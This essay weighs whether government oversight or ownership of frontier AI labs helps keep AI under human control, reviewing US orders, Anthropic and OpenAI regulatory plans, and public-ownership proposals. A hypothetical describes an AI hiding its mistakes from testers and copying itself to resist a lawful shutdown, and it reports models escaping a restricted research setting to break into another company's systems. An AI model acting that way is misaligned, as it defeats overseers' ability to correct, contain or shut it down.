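# Does state control of frontier AI development help or hinder keeping AI under human control?

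## What "state control" and "human control" mean

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the work of building them. Private companies do most of that work, led in the United States by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. China has its own private and partly private developers. A trained model consists of a very large list of numbers, called model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Producing the weights takes large clusters of specialised chips, which few organisations can afford.

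Governments care about frontier AI because of what the models can do. A model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who defend a hospital's network and the people who attack it. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, Anthropic considered its 2026 model Mythos so capable at this that it kept the model from the general public and gave it only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. Officials have a similar worry about biological weapons. Governments also want to use the models for intelligence work, military planning and economic strength, which can conflict with their role in protecting the public.

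### The ladder of state control

State control covers any power a government has over how people build, release or use frontier AI. It can be divided into four levels, from weakest to strongest: visibility, conditional permission, operational integration and ownership.

Visibility means that officials know what the companies are building. The clearest example is the US *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed that October and which is no longer in force. Its reporting rules relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies working on potentially dangerous models had to tell the Commerce Department about current and planned training, who held the model weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers and try to elicit harmful behaviour.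 Anyone with a very large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power.

Until the department wrote its own definitions, the rules applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. For clusters, the threshold was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at full speed, would need about twelve days to perform 10²⁶ operations. Some of the required test results concerned human control of the systems themselves. Companies had to report on the possibility of self-replication, and the order's definition of a dangerous model included one that could escape human oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

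Commerce officials drafted a permanent version in September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have had to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months and then answer follow-up questions, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. On 20 January 2025, Donald Trump revoked the 2023 order on which the draft was based, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). An order from June 2026 asks companies to let officials test models before release but does not require them to, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

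The second rung, conditional permission, gives officials the power to act on an alarming test result, which reporting alone does not. Under a licensing system, a company would need approval before a large training run or a release, much as a drug maker needs approval to sell a medicine. A cruder version lets officials block or withdraw models case by case. The United States has no licensing system for frontier AI, but it has used the cruder version. In mid-2026 the government made Anthropic suspend access to Fable 5, the public version of a Mythos model, because officials believed they had learned of a way around its safeguards.

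On the third rung, operational integration, the government and the companies take part in each other's work. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directed the defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry so that their staff could use the most advanced models, and to make sure that such systems were "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. Anthropic has placed engineers in the National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, according to The Cairo Review. Further steps on this rung would include secret development work and government priority on chips and electricity. Integration changes officials' incentives, because an agency that relies on a model has reasons to want its successor soon, whereas an inspector can wait for a safer one.

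Ownership is the strongest form of state control, and South Korea is moving towards it. From 2027 its government will put 4.7 trillion won of equity, about $3.5 billion, into building a frontier model. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won will buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, the rest will pay for training data, and participating companies must match the public money. The declared aim is to compete with China's leading open-source models, whose weights anyone can download. A centralized project would be a single organisation, run or supervised by government, that does all of a country's or bloc's frontier training. South Korea's plan stops short of that, since an older national programme for AI models will continue alongside it.

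American officials have so far only talked about owning AI companies. The nearest precedent is the chipmaker Intel, which agreed in August 2025 to give the government a 10 percent stake (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Trump says Intel agreed to give the government 10% of the chipmaker*). The following June, Trump and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders both favoured some public ownership of AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). In an interview published on 1 October 2026, Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading labs but said the government might take shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. He pointed to the money the government had made on Intel and repeated his opposition to AI regulation (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*).

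As that combination shows, a higher rung on the ladder brings the state further into a company's affairs but doesn't necessarily give officials more say over any particular decision. A 10 percent shareholder has less power over next week's release than an official who can order a suspension. Arguments for or against "state control" often go wrong because one person is thinking of test reports and the other of a secure government laboratory.

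### Soft nationalization

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would bring frontier AI into a project like the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, thought this unlikely. They expected the government to increase its control step by step while the companies stayed privately owned, a process they called soft nationalization. They contrasted it with total nationalization, in which the state takes over full ownership and control. They presented this as a forecast and did not recommend any of the measures.

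They argue that US officials will want control over the uses of AI that affect national security, because American private companies lead the field, advanced AI will affect the balance of power between states, and the US government has treated technological superiority as a top priority for decades. Officials can get this control without owning the companies. Cheng and Katzke list thirteen groups of measures, most of which range from mild to severe. Oversight ranges from data feeds to permanent government staff inside the labs, like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. Limits on development range from reporting requirements to a ban on training runs above some size. Shareholding starts at perhaps 10 to 25 percent and goes up to a full buyout.

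Outright seizure looks worse than these options. It would remove the competition that many American policymakers credit for their country's lead. It would also meet enormous legal and political resistance, because Google, Microsoft and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion when Cheng and Katzke wrote, and had tied their AI labs closely into the rest of the business. If a package of smaller measures already meets the security need, taking over the company would add expense with little benefit.

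The argument holds only as long as officials see AI as one strategic industry among several. A government would give shareholders' claims much less weight if it were convinced that a company was about to build a system that could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Cheng and Katzke allow for such cases and treat total nationalization as a last resort. It is also unclear how little government involvement their term covers. Airlines and drug makers file reports and undergo inspections, but people don't call them partly nationalized.

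Two years later, the forecast looks right that state control would grow, but the growth has been less orderly than it predicted. The Cairo Review judged in 2026 that soft nationalization was already under way in the United States, and expected it to advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. Washington abolished compulsory reporting in 2025. A year later it was suspending one model and bringing others into secret work, while testing before release remained voluntary. It used these stronger powers without first restoring compulsory reporting, the weakest power, which would help officials decide when to use the others.

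Cheng and Katzke also expected that the US government would not slow frontier AI development unless an international agreement bound rivals such as China as well. This matters more for human control than ownership does, because if they are right, state control can grow a great deal without anyone in government intending to slow development.

### Technical control and political control

"Human control" is as loose a phrase as "state control". It can mean technical control, which is people's ability to direct an AI system, correct it and shut it down. Much of the engineering behind this is called alignment, which means making a system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Loss of control is a severe failure of technical control, in which AI systems act against people's wishes and people can no longer stop them.

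"Human control" can also mean political control, the public's ability to decide, through institutions that answer to it, who directs AI and for what ends. Courts, elections, legislatures and a free press maintain this control, and engineers can do little to provide it.

Suppose a president has an AI system that runs the state's surveillance and payments, and orders it to find the organisers of the opposition and freeze their bank accounts. The system obeys, and it stops when the president tells it to, so an engineer would find no fault in it. But if no court can review the order and no election can remove the president, the public has no control over the system.

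Now suppose an elected government with working courts and an alert parliament puts an AI system in charge of defending its computer networks. During training, the system learned to hide its mistakes from testers. Parliament finds out and holds a fair and lawful vote to switch it off, but by then the system has copied itself across the machines it guards, and it keeps running.

A state could move from the second situation to the first. It might take over the labs, spend heavily on alignment until the systems did exactly as they were told, and shut out courts and journalists because the work was secret. That would establish technical control but end political control. The public needs technical control too, because it cannot decide a system's goals if nobody can steer the system.

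Official papers tend to deal with the technical side of control. For example, the 2023 order addresses deceptive models, and the 2026 memorandum uses the word "controllable" in this technical sense. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 was about political control. Anthropic would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and The Cairo Review describes the dispute as one over who gets to set such limits.

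### Races between companies and between states

Race dynamics are the pressure on rivals to spend less time and effort on safety for fear of being overtaken. For example, two companies might each want to test a new model for six months. If one does and the other releases after a month, the more careful company loses customers, investors and staff. So both test for a month, though both would have preferred six. A government can prevent this by ordering every company in the country to test for six months, which is the simplest case for state control, but it cannot give the same order to companies abroad.

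States race too, and the security dilemma gives them an extra reason to. The steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe, and the rival responds in kind. For example, a government might put its AI labs under military guard to prevent theft of the model weights. Officials in a rival country, who can see only soldiers, secrecy and a growing budget, might conclude that the government is building a weapon and bring their own labs closer to the army. The first government would take this as proof that it was right to post the guards, and the two would end up in a contest that neither wanted. According to the Cairo Review, such a spiral is beginning between the United States and China, where analysts on each side tend to interpret the other's tighter control of its labs as militarization.

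The same measure can therefore ease competition within a country and alarm other countries. For example, a strict testing rule may calm the competition among a country's own companies, but if the intelligence services run the tests in secret, other countries may see the rule as the start of a weapons programme.

### Where people disagree

One dispute is over whether state control slows the race or speeds it up. Those who expect it to help say that only a government can bind every company in its territory, and that only governments can make treaties. Those who expect it to hinder say that a state adds a bigger budget and military rivalry to what was a competition for customers. South Korea's project somewhat supports the second view, since its government is spending public money to catch up.

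Even a government able to slow AI development might use its leverage for other purposes. The Congressional Research Service noted that American policy has shifted since 2023 from AI safety, which includes alignment with human values, towards AI security, which means protecting AI from outside threats such as cyberattacks. Trump's case for taking shares in the labs was about financial returns. Officials who can hold back a dangerous model could also use that power to punish companies they dislike or spare companies they favour.

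Officials would also need the competence to judge systems that even the builders only partly understand, and to do it quickly enough for their verdict to matter. Some people think governments can gain this competence by hiring and learning, as they did with aircraft and medicines. Others expect governments to rely on the companies' own account of what the models can do, in which case the companies would still make the decisions despite the state's authority.

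The last disagreement is about who checks the government. For people who want more state control, the main concern is often that voters never chose the head of an AI company and cannot dismiss him, even though he answers to the law, investors and competitors. Their opponents reply that a government in charge of frontier AI would also write the law and command the police, and could classify the evidence that a court or newspaper would need to object.

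## The case for government testing with power to block a model

Many people who want more state control over frontier AI would leave its development and ownership to private companies. They want government to have the power to require testing of the most capable models and to keep dangerous models off the market. Their argument starts from the race between companies, and it holds even if everyone running those companies is sincere about safety.

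### Why caution is costly for a single company

In the earlier example, a company would like to test a new model for six months. With invented figures, suppose the delay would cost it $1 billion in postponed sales and $3 billion in business lost to a rival that did not wait. Testing would prevent an expected $20 billion of harm, but only $2 billion of that would fall on the company, through lawsuits and a damaged reputation. Testing would therefore cost the company $4 billion and save it $2 billion, so it releases the model early. For society, the benefit of testing would far exceed the cost, because the $3 billion only moves from one company to another.

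The company cannot solve this alone because it has no authority over its rival. The two could agree to wait, but competition law restricts agreements between rivals, either one could gain by breaking the deal, and a third company could ignore it. A government can make all of them wait. The company then loses only the $1 billion from the delay and avoids $2 billion of harm to itself, so it prefers to test. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a rule it does not follow on its own.

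Compulsory tests would not be enough on their own. A company that may still release a model after it fails faces the same pressure as before, at the moment when giving in does the most damage. If officials can block failed models, no company can win customers by releasing one.

Some companies would resist even a rule that bound all their rivals. If a company would bear only $500 million of the $20 billion, testing would still cost it more than it saved, so the state would have to overrule it. Heavier liability could make the company pay for more of the harm, but it cannot pay more than it owns, and paying damages would not undo a harm such as a pandemic.

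*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models part of this problem mathematically. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety training, then bargains with each firm over the access fee. The firms add their own safety training and compete for customers. Each firm's cost per unit of output is a + b/n^β, where n is the effective amount of safety data, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b scales the added cost of imperfect training, and β sets how quickly more data reduces that added cost.

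The provider pays for its safety training before it bargains, and the fee gives it only part of what the training is worth to the firms. It may therefore spend less than would maximise the industry's profits or the welfare of the whole market. A legal minimum raises spending, but a strict one cuts profits and may slow adoption or drive the provider out of the market. Laufer and colleagues had found in an earlier model that weak rules could lower safety, but Tsoy found no such effect. Tsoy's paper supports the claim that a company shares the benefit of its caution with others. It does not provide evidence about racing, because its main model has a single provider, and it covers only everyday errors such as bad advice.

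### Amodei's proposal

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which oversees American civil aviation. He compared frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated.

Anthropic previously supported weaker laws, such as California's SB 53, that made companies disclose their safety procedures and tests. Amodei explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have made companies work on the wrong things. He had seen this with Anthropic's own voluntary rules, where he thinks unimportant requirements can easily take up 95 percent of the compliance effort. Amodei now considers disclosure too weak because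 he thinks the skill of Anthropic's Mythos model at finding software flaws has put the danger beyond doubt, and that biological risks may soon follow.

His plan would cover models above a threshold of computing power. A qualified third party would test each one for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release if the assessment showed unacceptable risk, but only for those four risks and under rules against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, these ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering.

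Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), released with the essay, supplies the details. The rules would apply to companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's 2023 order, but the financial conditions would exclude small companies. Companies would publish a risk report at least every six months. The report would also cover models in internal use if these were substantially riskier than the ones on sale. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, examine the most capable models and publish a review. Because companies might choose lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

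Anthropic offers several options for giving an agency the power to block models. The agency could act if a company had not published the required reports and evaluations, if its evaluator was unqualified or had an interest in the result, or if the evaluator had too little time or access. It could also act if the company's or the evaluator's assessment found that the models in use posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could require the agency to go to court for each of these measures, with temporary orders available when a catastrophe was imminent.

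Another optional safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. This would make arbitrary blocking harder, but it would also make the evaluator's judgment decisive. If the agency's staff thought a model was dangerous but neither the company nor a properly chosen evaluator agreed, the agency could not act.

Anthropic's framework is also weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, but the framework does not require an evaluator to approve each model before release. Instead, the evaluator examines a company's models at regular intervals, and a violation leads to a ban on further releases.

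Regular inspection may do more to keep AI under human control than checks tied to a model's release. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, told Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that release checks would come under pressure to finish quickly. People inside a company can also misuse an unreleased model, or it can leak to an adversary. She recommended assessing each company's most capable models at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly. Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that in July, a month after Toner's comments, OpenAI's models escaped from the restricted setting researchers had put them in and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Since this happened during research, a rule that covered only public releases could have missed the danger.

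### OpenAI's alternative

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before Amodei's essay, proposed government testing without the power to block a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that already evaluates some models by agreement with their developers, would do the testing. Once CAISI had enough staff and equipment, companies would have to submit their most capable models to it before public release. CAISI could recommend safeguards, but the developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response to them. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

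*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology on OpenAI's blueprint of the same title, concludes that the plan's "mandatory" evaluation is close to advisory. A company that disagrees with CAISI can release its model anyway and then faces only bad publicity and possible liability for severe harm. Khan considers this workable for most of the plan but not for catastrophes, which no lawsuit can undo. The deadline adds to the problem, because companies can release more models without a finished test when the testers are more overloaded. Khan would match funding to the number of evaluations or give CAISI a limited extension when it runs late.

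OpenAI's plan therefore leaves much of the penalty for caution in place. A company that holds back a model after a bad result still loses customers to a competitor that releases one despite a similar result. Publishing the results reduces this disadvantage, but only as far as customers and investors care about them. OpenAI also maintains that no single company should decide the pace of AI development, which is hard to reconcile with letting each company decide on its own releases. Khan grants the plan one merit, that no government censor stands between a company and the public. Someone who fears officials more than companies could reasonably prefer it.

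The two companies also divide the testing differently. OpenAI would have the government test models before release and private assessors, certified by CAISI, carry out periodic checks. Anthropic would start with independent evaluators, although ideally it would like a government agency to be able to do the whole job. Khan suggests considering government testers from the start. Private testers are useful when there are too many products for officials to handle, but there are only about five frontier developers, and a government tester does not depend on fees from the company it is judging. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would let private testers take over gradually, but insists in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that the government must approve them and keep its own authority to act when they fail.

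OpenAI wants Congress to build on what California, New York and Illinois have worked out and then override state laws on the same risks. Anthropic would accept an override only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework, and only for the specific functions that Congress took over. Khan objects to OpenAI's approach because Congress could cancel the state laws at once, while CAISI would need years to develop its methods, and in the meantime companies might face no working rules. SB 53 is already in force, so an override could remove existing rules. In Massachusetts, the two companies lobbied for different versions of a bill. Anthropic backed one with independent tests every six months and civil penalties, while OpenAI endorsed one without them, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

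Both plans depend on tests that do not yet exist. Khan points out that experts have no accepted way to measure loss of control, or progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. Officials need convincing test results to justify blocking a model, so at first a power to block would probably work better against models that help people carry out attacks than against models that might escape human control.

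### The charge that incumbents want to shut out rivals

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture. Kahn reports that Sacks thinks Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Sacks calls the proposed regulator a "DMV for AI", after the offices that license American drivers, and predicts long queues of models waiting for approval. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* adds that only rich companies could afford independent testing. Advocates of regulation have also taken the problem seriously. *Certified Safe* (2024), which sets out a scheme for government approval of frontier models, discusses undue burdens on small and new firms.

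Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies and favour smaller competitors. The thresholds in Anthropic's framework support him on the cost of testing. They exempt a company that earns less than $500 million from AI and spends less than $1 billion on research. Khan compares the requirements in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches when it enters the frontier tier. Under Anthropic's thresholds, however, a company is already large by the time it has to test, and testing costs little compared with training a model. OpenAI's blueprint is harder to defend on this point because it gives no threshold.

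Kahn's broader defence is that large restaurant chains cope with food-safety rules more easily than small restaurants do, yet San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison does not help much, because the city could lose fifty restaurants with little effect on competition, while losing one of five frontier developers would matter a great deal.

The objection is stronger for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Developers cannot withdraw these models or update their safeguards after release, so an order to restrict one already in use would achieve little. Regulators therefore have good reason to be stricter before release, even though this would give an advantage to companies that keep their weights private, as Anthropic does with its models. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for open weights while addressing their particular risks.

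Capture can also happen through the tests themselves, and exempting small companies does not prevent this. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for such rules, warned that regulators who rely on private companies for expertise may come to favour industry's positions. Khan sees this danger in OpenAI's plan, because CAISI would develop its measures of self-improvement with the companies, using data they supply. Even a neutral law would then favour the companies that had shaped the tests. Khan proposes publishing the methods, having independent experts validate them and leaving the final wording to the public body. Khan also wants limits on staff moving between CAISI and the companies, which OpenAI's plan lacks even though CAISI would have to recruit from industry. This part of the objection succeeds against a regulator that relies on the companies' judgment, but it is a reason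 to have a more independent one.

Sacks also warns that an American regulator would handicap the United States against China, which would not adopt the same limits. Kahn answers that China already has stricter rules on labelling AI-generated content. Labelling rules do not delay the training of a model, so this reply does not address Sacks's concern. A national rule keeps cautious companies from losing ground to less cautious rivals only when those rivals have to obey it too.

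### Whether companies could stop by themselves

A company that believes its models are dangerous could also stop building them. Kahn reports that in 2026 OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and that some of its largest training runs were still on hold in August while it added safeguards.

Anthropic made a similar promise in its original 2023 policy, which committed it to pause development if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place in time. It dropped that promise in February 2026. An executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the reasoning. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least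 careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, but say the old promise was weaker than it looked because an escape clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level. Still, they think Anthropic could have made more commitments that would have burdened it little, such as minimum staffing for safety work or board approval before releasing very capable models. They also argue that a company with this view of competition should campaign harder for regulation, as Amodei did a few months later.

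Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind and it cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also promises to delay if all competitors with similarly capable models have strong safeguards and its own are weaker. It admits that it will often lack the information to know whether either condition holds. A regulator with access to every company could provide some of that information, and so make voluntary caution more likely even before it blocked a model.

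The objection does refute the claim that competition leaves companies no choice. OpenAI chose to pause, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". A company that stops avoids creating the risk from its own next model, whatever its rivals do, but it cannot reduce the risk from theirs. A partial pause of two weeks is little evidence that a company would accept a delay of many months. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had kept them unevenly, and outside checks on their current safety policies remain limited. A company that pauses voluntarily also decides for itself when to resume, on evidence that outsiders may never see.

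## The case for public ownership or a single government project

Even when a regulator can block a model, private companies still build it, guard it and profit from it. Some people want the government to go further and run frontier AI, or own part of it, but for different reasons. Those worried about security think only a state can keep foreign spies from copying model weights and keep the country ahead of China. Some object on democratic grounds to private owners holding a technology this dangerous. Others mainly want the public to share in the money. Politicians and commentators often combine these arguments, although they lead to very different institutions: a secret laboratory, an open public agency and an investment fund.

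### Protecting the weights and keeping the lead

Aschenbrenner made the security case for a government project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, to make existing weapons obsolete, so that a lead of a few months could decide a war. Foreign intelligence services would then make stealing the model weights their main task, and he thinks no private company could keep them out. Protection would require strict vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, secure workrooms, limits on researchers' freedom to leave and armed protection for data centres, and much of this can come only from a government.

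Theft would also take away time that a leading lab could use for safety work. Suppose an American lab is nine months ahead of its nearest Chinese rival when its tests give worrying results. It can delay its next training run by three months and still be ahead, which Aschenbrenner calls spending the lead. If the rival has already copied the weights, that lead is gone, and everyone's safety depends on the rival's precautions. An American regulator could not stop the rival from running the stolen model.

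Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation could work fast enough. He expects AI systems to take over AI research and compress many years of progress into about one. During that year, officials might learn in the same week that safety measurements were ambiguous and that China had stolen the model weights, and they would have to decide whether to delay. He thinks making such decisions is more like commanding an army than setting standards.

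He imagines the labs and cloud providers merging, more or less voluntarily, into a joint venture that works for the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. The government would not necessarily nationalize the companies. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would supply trillions of dollars. After the most dangerous period, the companies could develop civilian products, as Boeing drew on its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner.

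The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a proposal that sounds similar. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 commissioners approved, was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or surpass people at every mental task. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the project's suppliers would have to put its orders ahead of almost all others. These measures would speed up development, but they would not protect model weights, merge labs or make AI systems easier to control. The companies would remain responsible for technical control and would have more money to race.

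*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, supports Aschenbrenner on the danger of theft. It concludes that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab, but also that a national project would be hard to secure. The Manhattan Project failed to stop one of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs, from passing details of the bomb to the Soviet Union. The Soviets still needed four years to build and test their own, whereas someone who steals model weights needs only enough chips to run them. A merged project would also put several companies' secrets in one place.

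The theft argument therefore supports state protection better than it supports a state project, because intelligence agencies could vet staff and guard data centres while the companies stayed separate. To justify a single project, Aschenbrenner also has to show that regulators would be too slow and that separate companies would race each other, and people dispute whether merging them would reduce racing. His comparison with the atomic bomb is imperfect because the government was the bomb's only customer, whereas AI goes into thousands of ordinary products. A government can keep AI's military uses secret without controlling the rest.

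A well-run project could improve technical control by making theft harder and freeing researchers from the pressure to release products. It would not by itself give them a way to align AI systems, and leaders under orders to beat China might refuse to give up any of their lead to work on safety. Aschenbrenner himself is unsure that the government would be competent. He recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of government money for his early nuclear research, and that in 1941 an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months.

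### Who should command a dangerous technology

Aschenbrenner also argues that a company's chief executive should not command superintelligence, just as they should not command a nuclear arsenal. Courts, laws and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American military. He writes that the special governance arrangements of AI labs, by contrast, failed their first test. He is presumably referring to 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within days.

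These restraints work only if legislators and judges know what the government is doing. Aschenbrenner points out that Congress as a whole, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project, and he suggests that the Senate should confirm the new project's key officials. Confirmation would let senators reject a bad appointment, but it would not tell them a year later what the laboratory was training or whom the president was using it against, which is what critics of concentrated power worry about.

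Writers on the left start from distrust of the companies' owners. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose that the government take over the two companies if they fail financially. The research teams would become national laboratories under congressional oversight. The data centres would work like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and strictly regulated prices. Researchers would earn civil-service pay, and executives and investors would not get generous payouts.

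A publicly owned laboratory could cancel a training run without losing customers or upsetting investors. Schneier and Sanders want fewer competing runs and would give up the goal of replacing people with artificial general intelligence. Both changes would lower the risk of losing control of models at the labs that adopted them, though other companies and countries could continue. Political control would also improve, because Congress could question the staff and the public could inspect the models. Aschenbrenner wants the opposite of this openness. If it extended to the weights, anyone could download a dangerous model and remove its safeguards.

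A more basic weakness is that the plan starts only when a company fails. A model powerful enough to threaten human control would probably attract many paying customers, so the government would be most likely to acquire the labs when they mattered least. Investors have so far shown no sign of giving up on the labs. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in June 2026, according to the Associated Press (2026).

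The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take the AI companies without waiting for a failure, and to pay their owners nothing. He sees this as a question of sovereignty, because a few rich men hold what he calls a weapon of mass destruction. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) reprints his late October column for the news outlet Zeteo and answers readers who had taken it for a bailout plan.

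Much of Ackerman's evidence comes from the industry. One Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, yet still works there. Ackerman says outsiders cannot tell whether such forecasts are sincere or a way to raise the companies' value, and he thinks both possibilities count against the present owners. He also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic. By his account, it would let regulators block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He treats this as permission to cause any smaller harm. That is unfair, because a limit on one emergency power does not make smaller harms legal.

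Ackerman would use the Defense Production Act to force the companies to cooperate. The plan would face serious legal obstacles. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

Ackerman complains that the AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but confiscating them, even lawfully, would hand them to the president who directs it. His evidence that private owners are unaccountable does not show that a government would be better. Changing the owner also would not improve technical control of AI unless the new owner slowed development or spent more on safety.

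### Giving the public a share

Most of the political attention in 2026 went to a milder idea, that the public should own shares. On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would put half of every large AI company into a public fund. It would cover companies with more than $200 million in annual receipts from AI models, data centres, AI hardware or advanced robotics. A company with 100 shares would have to issue another 100 to the government, according to *An End to AI Competition*, a critique by the American Action Forum, a conservative think tank. Existing owners would keep their shares but own half as much of the company.

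The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, assuming a 5 percent annual payout. The money would come from the companies' dividends, though Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not yet profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Wilkins and Tucker (2026), who support public stakes, expect much less. Their *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* puts the likely dividends in the tens of billions of dollars. A payout of $50 billion would give each person about $150.

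Altman suggested public stakes to Trump early in 2025, and later talks centred on companies giving up shares voluntarily, according to Fortune (2026). In July 2026 Altman was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give the US government a 5 percent stake (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic, according to Stan. In June, Trump described public ownership as a partnership with the American people. In a late September interview with TIME, he put the government's gain on its Intel shares at about $60 billion. Senator Sanders dismissed offers of 5 percent as an attempt to "buy off the public", the Associated Press reported.

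He has a point about control. A shareholder with 5 percent of a company receives 5 percent of its dividends but loses any vote in which the other owners unite against it. Managers, overseen by a board that the majority elects, usually decide whether to release a model or begin a training run without a shareholder vote. A small shareholding also does not give the government a right to see safety tests. Altman's proposal would therefore leave technical control unchanged and add almost nothing to political control.

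A government can attach special rights to a small shareholding. The Trump administration let a Japanese company buy US Steel on the condition that the government receive a "golden share", which carries a veto over certain decisions. Within months the administration had forced US Steel to reopen a plant in Illinois, according to Wilkins and Tucker. A golden share in an AI company could include a veto over releases. But the power would come from the veto, and Congress could create the same veto by law for every company without buying or seizing shares.

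Sanders's bill would give the public much more power than a small stake would. The government would receive half of each class of shares, so founders could not keep control through a special class with extra votes. A seven-member commission would cast the public's votes and choose its representatives on each board. These directors could put public safety ahead of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. With half the votes, they could probably block a dangerous project, but they would need allies to pass their own proposals.

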